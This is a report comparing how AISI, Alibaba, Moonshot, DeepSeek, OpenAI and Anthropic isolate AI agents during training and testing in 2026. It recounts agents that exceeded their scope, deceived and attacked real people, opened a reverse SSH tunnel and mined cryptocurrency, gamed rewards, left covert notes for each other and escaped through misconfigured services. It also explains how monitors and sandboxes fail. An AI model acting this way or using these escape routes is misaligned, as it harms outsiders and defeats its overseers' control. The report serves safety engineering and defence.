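AISI had opened the network to the agents, so they did not have to defeat a boundary to use it. The virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems as intended, and AISI reports that no agent tried to break out or attack those systems. This is the only clear case of granted access, as defined above, among the major incidents of that summer.

The task had a configuration error. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the range as unsolvable within the permitted scope. This resembles the unsolved tasks in OpenAI's ExploitGym test, and AISI agrees that near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to use forbidden methods. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so fixing the prompt alone would not have prevented the behaviour.

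The usual technical remedies would not have helped either. A stronger sandbox would have protected the host, which was never in danger. A check of the network from inside the sandbox would have confirmed that the internet was reachable, as planned. The search for misconfigurations that AISI described in July could not have flagged the connection as an error, because it was the intended setting.

AISI gives two reasons for opening the network. Human attackers have the internet, so a test without it might underestimate a model, and agents needed to download tools. The second is a weak reason for open access, since an allowlist or a package mirror could have supplied most tools. AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so the tests in which it had removed the hacking filters also had the loosest network.

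AISI says it had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had good reasons to revisit it in the week before the incident. On 21 July AISI published its finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. On the same day OpenAI gave its first public account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and on 23 July Anthropic stopped its own hacking tests. AISI may have needed more than four days to redesign its test, but it could have paused the test in much less time.

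AISI had not told the agents to avoid the open internet or to leave real people alone. AISI says it had previously been unclear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. Its later experiments cast doubt on how much the instructions would have achieved. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for unsound reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less marked results in models from other developers.

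In some of these experiments, AISI gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Telling a model that its target is real is not quite the same as forbidding the attack. In Anthropic's reruns of an earlier incident, hints that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to continue. A clear prohibition is easy to add and worth including, but a tester who relies on one is trusting the model to keep strangers safe. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

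### Realistic tests and closed ones

The argument for realistic tests is that AISI is trying to find out, before the public gets access to a model, what a capable attacker could do with it. If a test withholds tools that an attacker would have, a dangerous model may get a reassuring score. AISI had already moved away from simple exercises for this reason. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that public capture-the-flag tasks were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and barely represented the monitoring that a defender would have. AISI's ranges added several operating systems, more lifelike networks and defensive software.

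An open test can also show how a model behaves, which is harder to predict than its skill. AISI says it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and nobody had designed a test for this behaviour. If the range had been closed, Mythos 5 would have had no software maintainer to deceive, and AISI might not have known to look for it.

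The plain objection to this is that the maintainer never agreed to take part. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, argues in a commentary that realism doesn't entitle a tester to experiment on other people's systems or contact people who don't know about the test. The tester gets the information, while strangers bear part of the risk. The objection applies however useful the results are, and a government body is in a particularly poor position to dismiss it.

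Open internet access can also spoil the measurement it is meant to improve. A test on a range should measure whether the model can break into the simulated network. The score is a weaker measure of that ability if the model spends its time pressing a stranger to accept malicious code, or finds a ready-made answer online. Agents at DeepSeek and OpenAI had looked for outside help of this kind.

AISI's own work after the incident is the strongest evidence that researchers can study such misconduct without exposing strangers to it, at least now that they know to look for it. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the misconduct with simulated people. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

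A model's attack on a simulated maintainer can be hard to interpret, because the model might have noticed that the maintainer was not real. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 also excused its behaviour towards real people by claiming they were not real. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore doesn't reliably distinguish harmless from dangerous behaviour.

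Simulated targets can also be hard enough to measure skill. In December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the research part of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

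Zero Energy was still easier or simpler than a real company in several ways. It had automatic protection on its computers but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. It had no employees at work and none of the cloud services that most organisations use. AISI had also turned off a Windows protection that relies on virtualisation because it worked badly inside the range's own virtual machines, so in that respect the way the range was built did make it less realistic. But testers can list such gaps beside the result, and several of them, such as the lack of security staff, would remain even if the model had internet access.

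Diario TI proposes testing models in stages. A model would first be tested in simulated networks with copies of real services, then in monitored environments with a few approved destinations and decoy data. Testers would allow contact with outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a list of permitted destinations, a monitor that can block actions, and human approval for anything that changes an outside system. Someone outside the team measuring the model's full ability would also have the power to stop the test.

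This is a sensible compromise for tests on AISI's scale. People can review the important outgoing actions in 122 runs, though not in the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched at once. If a person had to approve any change to an outside site, the reviewer would have caught the proposal to the open-source project before it was posted, and the agent could still have read documentation and downloaded tools. Someone outside the team running a test needs the authority to stop it because the team has a reason to let a promising run continue.

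Developers have since moved towards closed tests as well. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, OpenAI now says that live internet access isn't necessary for training or "most evaluation". TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic has disabled live web access for its internal evaluations. This leaves room for exceptions, but a tester who wants an open connection has to justify it. Downloading tools is not a good enough reason, and a test of how a model treats strangers can use simulated people.

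### What AISI changed by October

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after the incident and promised to make three changes before resuming them. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that the institute had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation work. Several AISI teams worked on the changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency.

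The first change was to restrict internet access, which had been the default for hacking tests. AISI had promised to build fine-grained network controls into its ranges and to require a specific justification for opening a connection. This is the most dependable of the three changes because blocking a connection works regardless of how the model interprets its surroundings.

AISI also introduced live monitoring that can flag or block actions outside a test's scope. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had said in August that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (UKTN, 2026). In July, such monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour up to three days before the Tor alert. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, but it made this claim after it knew what the behaviour looked like.

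The third change was to the design of the tests. AISI committed to checking that each task is correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route, and to limiting in advance what an agent could do if it went beyond its remit. The checks address the faulty prompts, but the limits matter more because some agents had misbehaved even with correct prompts.

AISI called this work a first phase, and it covers only "most" evaluation activity. In August it had also promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and to arrange an independent review by METR, whose scope the two were still discussing. That review would be more independent than the investigations published on 23 October, in which AISI examined its own test and Anthropic examined its own model. METR did adopt AISI's sandboxing tools with AISI's help, so it is not entirely separate from AISI.

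At about the same time, a restriction unrelated to the security of AISI's sandboxes ended. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from accessing certain frontier models. On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing such models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Narayan also announced that AISI, the NCSC and a government department would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents. AISI published proposed practices for AI developers the same day.

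The NCSC also helped review the security design of Zero Energy. Even so, a misconfigured router inside the range let the models reach protected services without first taking over the outer machines, a step AISI had meant to require. The error made the test easier but endangered nobody, because the services behind the router were simulated. A similar error at the outer edge of a range could put a model in contact with real systems. A design review can miss a mistake in building or configuring the network, so AISI would have to test the finished boundary from inside to find it.

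## What other developers have published about their training sandboxes

AISI described its sandboxes in detail partly because something had gone wrong in them. Other developers mostly describe theirs in technical papers for engineers on how to run many sandboxes quickly and cheaply. These papers include many figures on speed and scale but far fewer on security. In one exception, researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, reported an incident during training.

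### Alibaba's ROME agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), by a team affiliated with Alibaba, describes how the team trained ROME, an agent that writes software and does other work on a computer. A system called ROCK creates a separate sandbox for each task and can run tens of thousands at once. Its proxy, Rocklet, applies a separate policy to each sandbox's outbound traffic. The team presents these policies as a way to limit the damage from a misbehaving agent.

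Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic probed the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured outbound rule or an intruder. But the violations recurred across several runs, at times when the agent was using tools and running code.

In one case, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. Such a tunnel lets someone outside a network send commands into it, and rules against incoming connections don't stop it because the connection starts from inside. The team also found that the agent had used graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its task instructions didn't call for the tunnel or the mining, and it needed neither to complete the tasks.

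It is unclear whether this was an escape, and the repair would depend on how the agent opened the tunnel and got processors for mining. Rocklet should have blocked a tunnel to an arbitrary outside address. The policy for that sandbox may have allowed the connection or not been in force, or the agent may have found a way around Rocklet. Sandboxes for code usually have no access to the processors that run and train the model, so either the team had given these sandboxes their own processors or the agent reached servers that should have been off limits.

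The team attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the agent use tools freely. This explanation is less certain than the match in timing, because a scoring program that runs software tests gives no reward for mining, so it is hard to see what the training would have reinforced. The team's logs show the agent taking the steps that led to the traffic, which fits an agent that decided to mine but might also fit one that installed a package with a hidden miner.

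In response, the team built training examples in which an ordinary task contains a trap. In one, the agent could finish a code-editing task faster by changing protected system files. The team then trained the model on solutions that avoid the traps. In its account of the incident, the team doesn't mention any change to ROCK or the network policies. Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers also added tighter restrictions, but doesn't specify them. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's request for comment.

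Training a model to avoid such behaviour is worthwhile, but another model could still use the tunnel. A strict allowlist would probably have disrupted the team's work very little, because the team packaged the software for each task in advance and, before reinforcement learning, had already discarded tasks that depended on unreliable outside services. The cloud firewall was independent of the sandboxes, as a second layer should be, and it alerted the team to the violations. But they continued after the first alerts, so the firewall was better at detecting violations than at stopping them.

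### Moonshot's microVMs

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, appears to have strengthened its isolation within a year. In September 2025, *Kimi-Dev* described a system that ran more than 10,000 sandboxes at once as containers on Kubernetes. It drew on more than 25,000 software images and destroyed each sandbox after use. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot used Firecracker microVMs. The documentation for the open-source system behind them, kvcache-ai's *AgentENV*, reports 1.5 million images in production. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, the training used 51 million microVM sandboxes.

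Moonshot may have used the two systems side by side rather than replacing one with the other. Either way, K3 shows that a developer can give every training sandbox its own kernel at a very large scale.

The Hugging Face intrusion can't have prompted Moonshot to choose microVMs. Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* reports that Moonshot first presented K3 and its sandbox system, AgentENV, on 16 and 17 July, a few days before OpenAI's first public account of the intrusion. Moonshot had already trained K3 by then. AgentENV's documentation emphasizes how many different environments the system can run and how it saves disk space. Moonshot may also have wanted stronger security, but it could have chosen microVMs for practical reasons alone.

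Other developers report similar numbers. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, mentions tens of thousands of sandboxes running at once. Such figures show that a system can handle the load of training, but they don't show what an agent inside a sandbox could reach.

### DeepSeek's mixed system

DeepSeek's description is much more detailed. Huang and colleagues use containers for most software tasks and recommend Firecracker microVMs for security work. The containers run inside virtual machines, so an agent that breaks out of its container can interfere with others in the same virtual machine but must still escape that machine to reach the physical host. This isolation is weaker than giving each sandbox its own kernel but stronger than running containers directly on the host.

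Researchers' software has to choose the type of sandbox for each task, and it can choose poorly. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine, but it ran them in its own container and crashed the kernel. Huang and colleagues call this an accident, but it shows that at least one task involving real attacks ran in a container, against their recommendation.

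The platform also has an option that uses fewer resources for short tasks, such as compiling a program. It runs these tasks in existing containers, which it reuses after a "best-effort" attempt to clean them. If the cleaning misses something, one task could leave a file or a running program for the next. Agents at OpenAI left messages for one another on a shared server, and agents could use a container that isn't fully clean in the same way, on a smaller scale.

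DeepSeek keeps its GPU servers on a separate network from the sandboxes, and commands and results can pass between them only through one gateway. This protects the model's weights and would make it harder for an agent to take over training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. With its V4.1 models, DeepSeek also moved the agent loop off those servers and onto the sandbox platform, so that long runs would survive when a training job was interrupted. The move probably helps security too, because a program that handles the model's output no longer runs on the same servers as the model. Anthropic had moved Cowork's agent loop in the opposite direction, out of its virtual machine, also for reliability.

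Much of the paper is about reducing the resources that sandboxes use. Abhishek Bhardwaj of OpenAI had named memory use as a drawback of microVMs, and DeepSeek's engineers measured two remedies. The first lets microVMs on the same machine share one copy of the files they all read, which cut peak memory use by 40.2 per cent but raised peak processor use from 26.5 to 41.4 per cent. The second finds file data that a microVM has stopped using and returns the memory to the host. It barely changed peak memory use but reduced total use over time by 21.2 per cent. A microVM on this platform still needs more memory than a container and starts more slowly, but the size of the gap depends partly on how much engineering work the developer does.

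Start-up time also depends on how the software reaches the sandbox. In one week, DeepSeek's tasks used more than 130 terabytes of container images, far more than one machine could store. A running task read only 4 to 13 per cent of the data in the images that the engineers sampled, so DeepSeek fetches files when the sandbox first needs them. In a test with 8,192 containers, the whole job took about 35 minutes with this method, compared with more than an hour when each machine downloaded complete images first.

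Huang and colleagues tested these performance features but not the access controls, which they describe as only a partial solution and not a general defence against destructive behaviour. The paper is therefore good evidence that strong isolation can be efficient, but much weaker evidence that DeepSeek's particular barriers hold.

### Security that protects the score

When these papers do discuss security, they often focus on cheating. An agent that finds a ready-made answer earns a reward without learning the skill. At DeepSeek, agents searched log files for leftover answers and tried to forge requests from the training software. Some tried to replace the program that runs their commands to get past checks.

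DeepSeek responded with rules that limit which files and internal connections an agent can use, even when the agent has administrator rights in its sandbox. One agent then tried to reach the protected files through an obscure file-system operation. The attempt damaged the file system so badly that the system shut it down. The agent was apparently only looking for answers, but it disrupted the infrastructure.

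*LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system for coding agents that uses network limits for the same purpose. A sidecar, a helper program that runs next to the sandbox with higher privileges, enforces the limits, and the agent can't change them. But if the sidecar shares a kernel with the agent's container, a kernel flaw could defeat it, as with Amazon's outbound rules. The system also hides the software's version history while the agent works, because the history may contain the correct solution. It packs everything the tests need into the image in advance, so the tests don't depend on the internet.

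Preventing cheating gives developers a reason to close the network even if they aren't worried about harm to outsiders. An agent that can't reach GitHub can't copy an answer from it or attack it. But a defence designed to protect the score can miss behaviour that doesn't affect it, such as ROME's mining. The agent's solutions would have passed or failed the same tests whether or not it mined, so a check for cheating wouldn't have detected the mining.

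### Cheaper and lighter sandboxes

Smaller teams often train with open-source software and rent the sandboxes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls Docker containers the most common way to isolate an agent's code. It also describes E2B, a commercial service that runs each sandbox in a Firecracker microVM and starts it in under 200 milliseconds. According to *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), the training framework slime uses E2B, and the framework verl Uni-Agent uses the services Modal and veFaaS.

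Renting sandboxes from a service such as E2B becomes expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning, so Agent Lightning runs agents as standard jobs on the user's own Kubernetes cluster. Such a job normally runs in an ordinary container, unless the cluster's operator has added gVisor or a similar tool. A team that leaves E2B to save money may therefore lose the separate kernel E2B provided, weakening isolation without having decided to. Agent Lightning records what agents do during training, partly to catch cheating and other bad behaviour, but the records help only if someone examines them.

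Some researchers consider even containers too heavy. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) replaces them with two older Linux features that give each task its own view of the file system. Each environment takes up only about 100 megabytes and starts much faster than a container. These features keep tasks from overwriting one another's files, which is enough for an agent that makes innocent mistakes, but they are a weaker barrier than a container against an agent that tries to escape.

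Slow sandboxes hold up training. Yan and colleagues explain that the model can continue learning from finished runs while others wait for a sandbox, but each waiting run takes up a place that another could have used. *NitroBox*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes part of the delay to features that reinforcement learning doesn't need, such as multi-tenancy, where several customers share a system that needs barriers to keep them apart. A research cluster has no such customers, but the same barriers also separate an agent from the machines and services around it, so a developer that removes them for speed needs some other protection.

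### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these papers describes the research clusters of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Models from Google and Meta did get into real companies' systems, but from test environments that Irregular ran, so those incidents reveal little about how either company isolates its own training. Comparing the three with the developers above would require evidence from their safety frameworks, model cards or engineering posts. The lack of such evidence here does not mean their isolation is weak. A company may use strong barriers and keep the details private, and a detailed paper like DeepSeek's reveals faults that less open developers could also have.

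The table compares the training sandboxes that have a usable description. A dash marks missing information and doesn't mean that the network was open.

| Developer | Kind of isolation | Network rule | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot (Kimi-Dev) | Containers on Kubernetes | — | September 2025 | *Kimi-Dev* |
| Alibaba (ROME) | One sandbox per task, built from Docker images; kernel separation unclear | Separate policy for each sandbox, enforced by a proxy | December 2025 | *Let It Flow* |
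| Moonshot (Kimi K3) | Firecracker microVMs | — | July 2026 | kvcache-ai |
| DeepSeek | Containers inside virtual machines; microVMs recommended for security tasks | Separate allowlist for each task | September 2026 | Huang and colleagues |
| Amazon | Containers that share a kernel | Outbound rules inside each sandbox's slice of the network | October 2026 | Yan and colleagues |
| Tencent | gVisor | — | 2026 | Tan and colleagues |

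## How OpenAI and Anthropic rebuilt their research environments

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had to strengthen sandboxes that many training and test runs already depended on, and each stopped some of those runs to do it. OpenAI did most of its rebuilding after the July intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic had started in April, but its early work did not cover the outside tests in which its models attacked real organisations.

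### OpenAI's emergency measures

OpenAI repaired its package server on 5 and 6 July, fixing the flaw it knew about but leaving the server connected to the internet. On 20 July, once it realised that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI made microVMs compulsory in its research container service, cut outbound access and blocked the package server, which it later removed. Agents had found different ways through the server before and after the repair, so removing it was safer than repairing it again.

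OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, that it also paused inference by its most advanced models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with internet access. Both reinforcement learning and testing require inference, which means running a model to produce output. OpenAI fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

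The new isolation rules covered both the code that models write and any software that an attacker could take over while it processes a model's output. AISI had noted the danger of such a takeover in its own testing framework.

On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its risk framework. It set its strictest requirements for work with Astra, for models specialised in hacking and for all other hacking-related work. On 18 August OpenAI still had a significant number of Astra workloads to move to the new environments, and it was moving safety and alignment research first. It had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

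Monitoring now takes more computing power. OpenAI's new system uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, then passes suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI required the system whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools in reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it covered every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors.

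### The August plan

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI set out a more permanent design. High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in virtual-machine sandboxes behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster.

Two layers would not have been enough in July, because agents got out through a service that the outbound controls treated as trusted. In its plan, OpenAI therefore also committed to isolating, restricting or replacing every service that high-risk code can still contact, and to preventing services from changing their own network boundaries. It banned internet access for high-risk work, including indirect access through another system, and allowed only a service that supplies stored web content. Live pages remained available to other research, with case-by-case approval.

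For high-risk work, this design meets the first two requirements of hardened isolation. It may not meet the third, because several sandboxes may still be able to write to the same "restricted" service. The plan's coverage also depends on which work OpenAI counts as high-risk or untrusted. Agents first misused the package server in May, during a spreadsheet task and a search for a protein file, and few people would have rated either as dangerous. The plan covers such tasks if OpenAI treats all code written by its models as untrusted. But if each team rates its own work, a task that looks harmless could run without the stronger isolation and lead to another incident.

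The plan also addresses the 27 June decision to let a hacking test continue after staff saw suspicious activity. OpenAI was developing tools to stop all tests involving a given type of work, type of agent or task, so that responders would not have to find each run separately. It was also working on a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff failed to respond to an alert. Another measure was to add tripwires based on deception, such as a false password that no legitimate task would use. These would be especially useful in hacking tests, where other suspicious activity, such as a port sweep, may be part of the job.

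Several of these measures were unfinished. OpenAI's report lists them under "changes made", but often describes them as still in development.

### The incident of 20 September

Less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan, a research model in training got limited internet access through a misconfigured name-lookup service. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached an outside company's chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

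A DNS resolver translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. A sandbox usually needs one even without internet access, because its programs have to find the internal machines they are allowed to use. When an ordinary resolver has no record of a name, it forwards the query to other servers, which may be on the public internet. The operator of a closed network therefore has to restrict the resolver to approved names. Otherwise it gives the sandbox an indirect route out of the closed network, as the package server did.

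A misconfiguration left the gap, but the model still had to find and use it, so this case was more complex than the open connections in Irregular's tests.

The incident casts doubt on how much of the August design was working. On 18 August OpenAI had said that its controls were designed so that the compromise of one workload or supporting service would not by itself open access to the internet, but on 20 September one wrong setting was enough to open it. The second layer may not yet have protected this run. Or it may have been in place but let the resolver's traffic through, perhaps because its designers regarded name lookups as harmless. If both layers made an exception for the same service, the second would have added little protection.

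### The pause and the offline web

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It says the pause lasted 11 days, which matches the time from the incident to the restart on 1 October. It explained the changes on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI's own summary, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says the company had already built an "offline world" of stored web pages before the September incident. The model found a way outside it. The September pause therefore seems to have been mainly for strengthening and testing a closed environment that OpenAI was already using, at least in that run. Some news reports instead present offline training as a response to the incident.

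The offline world replaces the live web with a large, searchable collection of saved pages. Models can still use browsers, other applications and programming tools, and can learn to search and navigate. They can learn to read websites from saved pages, but those pages can't respond as a real site would when a model places an order or changes a setting, so OpenAI also uses simulated online environments. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised them to contact.

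This protects outsiders better than an instruction to behave well, because a model that submits a form in a simulated shop affects nobody. It probably makes training somewhat less realistic. Saved pages also go out of date, and a task may need a page that nobody saved. The misuse in May began when agents lacked files they needed, so missing pages could give agents new reasons to look for a way out of the environment. OpenAI will have to check that agents can solve each task with the stored material.

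The collection could also become another message board if it keeps anything that agents send to it. When OpenAI reviewed its training records after July, it found agents that had written notes into shared systems, sometimes only to help them remember something or to test a system. Other agents found the notes, concluded that they were not alone and began to cooperate. Keeping the collection read-only would prevent the simplest form of this communication.

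OpenAI's training environment still has some outside connections. According to TechCentral.ie, OpenAI considers complete isolation impractical for now because some monitoring and testing needs them. Business Standard reports that the connections OpenAI kept after July are for metrics, logging and authentication. Physical separation would remove even these, but *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune that it would require stationing research teams at data centres around the world.

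### Testing the new boundary

Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of its own agents attack the boundary. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти знову намагалися обійти ізоляцію* (2026) reports that OpenAI built separate copies of its research infrastructure with extra monitoring and automatic checks. It told the agents to reach the real internet, get into systems outside their permitted area and contact agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The models included GPT-6 Astra Cyber, then unreleased, and another advanced internal model.

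OpenAI made the exercise easier for the attacking agents than an ordinary run would be. It gave them the infrastructure's source code and configuration, along with documents describing possible weaknesses. In some scenarios, OpenAI assumed that the inner protections had already failed and started an agent with full control of the host machine. These scenarios matter most for judging the second network layer, because agents that attack only from inside a strong sandbox may never reach it.

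The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens. Every 100 billion would cover 40,000 attempts of the maximum length AISI allowed in its test of container escapes. OpenAI warns that the token count shows the scale of the exercise but doesn't translate directly into a number of flaws found.

The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from virtual machines. They also found hidden ways to communicate between isolated tasks, and they gained limited internet access through almost all of the remaining connected services. OpenAI says it patched the flaws, tightened network restrictions and added checks for covert communication. It also contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and gVisor.

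OpenAI's summary is more reassuring than the list of findings. OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. That leaves open the possibility of routes that were hard to use or that the monitors would have noticed. The boundary therefore still depends partly on monitoring, which protects outsiders only if OpenAI responds before an agent does damage. OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models may find weaknesses that its current ones missed.

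OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and inference with its most advanced models on 1 October. It has reserved substantial computing power to attack its own boundary continuously. It now includes the results in its safety cases, the documented arguments and evidence it uses to decide whether a training run or test is safe enough to proceed. This is a clear improvement on the July restart, when agents reached the internet within two days of the server's repair. But Engadget notes that OpenAI hasn't said what would have to improve before it restores internet access.

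### OpenAI's account of 18 November

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the resulting system, which combines low-privilege sandboxes, virtual machines, and an outer network boundary that separates whole clusters from the internet. OpenAI says the July intrusion showed that it can't rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models.

If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Any such contact breaks the rules of offline training, so the staff on call no longer decide whether to stop.

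For other cases, OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which can stop model output in a research workload within 35 seconds of a command. It is built into the servers that run the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own shutdown procedure.

Control Room shortens only the last step of a response, after staff have investigated an alert and decided to act. Stopping the model may not stop programs it has already started. A relay like the one agents set up on Hugging Face's site in May could stay there after the model had stopped, so responders would still have to close the sandboxes and look for anything left outside them.

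The offline rule applies during research. Once OpenAI starts using a model internally, employees can give it access to the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's training, other safeguards and live monitoring. The strongest isolation therefore covers the period when a model may not have finished its safety training. A model that behaves well only during research could still cause trouble later.

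### What Anthropic changed before July

Anthropic began rebuilding in early April, before any public report of these incidents. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. The new Mythos model was a valuable target for well-equipped attackers, and Anthropic's staff were using far more autonomous agents. Anthropic made security a company-wide goal that took priority over research where necessary.

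Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. It cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating. It also retired shared internal services and old configurations, and tightened the environments where its workloads run. Some of these changes address weaknesses, such as shared services, that OpenAI's agents exploited a few months later.

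About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left model training to help, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers stayed for two or three months, they contributed roughly 300 to 450 person-months. Only part of that went into isolation, since they also worked on reliability and privacy.

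That same month, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on all changes to its production RL environments. It did so more because of the quality of the tasks than because of the sandboxes around them. Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them, and a growing number rewarded cheating or did not work properly. It had also found that some runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each one had to pass a new review before Anthropic used it again.

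Better tasks can still make a boundary safer, because they give a model less practice in getting around obstacles. Anthropic tested this by training a model on 80 real environments that it knew allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack internal systems and those of outside companies. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

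The experiment is good evidence that cheating in training can lead to attacks on a boundary. It is weaker evidence of how much the freeze achieved, because Anthropic used only faulty environments in the experiment but had flagged only about a tenth of the environments in ordinary use. Another model also simulated the results of every action. Anthropic concedes that its checks were imperfect, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

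According to Anthropic, the spring's work did not cover capability tests, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Blocking outbound traffic from Anthropic's own clusters could not close an open connection on Irregular's network.

### What Anthropic changed after July

Besides setting rules for outside testers, Anthropic used the pause in its hacking tests to move the high-risk internal ones to "more robust isolation". It doesn't say what kind, but it does say it is asking unreleased models to try to escape from its virtualisation software, so the design probably includes virtual machines.

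Anthropic also added a classifier that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its environment, trying to escape or unexpectedly reaching the internet. If so, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This response is faster than OpenAI's arrangement in August, which gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. But the classifier stops only what it detects, and a false alarm can end a legitimate test.

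Live blocking is harder to use in training, because a model that loses reward each time the classifier catches it may learn to avoid detection and keep the bad behaviour. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a version of live blocking meant to avoid this problem. By the end of August most reinforcement learning had resumed, although some environments still needed a manual review or an improved classifier.

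A search of recent internal tests found no case in which a model had broken through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside systems. Models had used several misconfigurations, but none of these led to the compromise of a system outside the sandbox. Even so, a wrong setting can be enough to let a model out, as OpenAI found three weeks later. Anthropic said it was still correcting the misconfigurations.

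In the autumn Anthropic also began to limit its newest models' access to the open internet, about two weeks before OpenAI announced offline training.

### How the two rebuilds compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | MicroVMs compulsory in the research container service from 20 July | Tighter environments from April; stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests after July |
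| Network | Two layers planned in August; no live internet in training of the most advanced models | Clusters block outbound traffic by default, from the work begun in April; live web access off for internal evaluations by October |
| Checking | Agents with source code attack copies of the infrastructure | Models probe the sandboxes and virtualisation software; automated search of past tests |
| Stopping a run | Automatic stop on internet contact; 35 seconds after a manual command | Classifier blocks the action and ends the task |
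| Time | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release; 11-day pause in training and evaluation of the most capable models | Month-long freeze on changes to RL environments; several weeks' pause for higher-risk ones |
| Staff and computing | Monitoring needs about 20 per cent of the computing it watches | About 150 engineers reassigned |

To its credit, Anthropic blocked outbound traffic by default before an incident forced it to. OpenAI has published more about how it tested its new boundary, including unfavorable results. Neither record shows that one company's clusters are now safer than the other's, because the descriptions differ too much in detail and a company that looks harder for flaws will usually find more to report.

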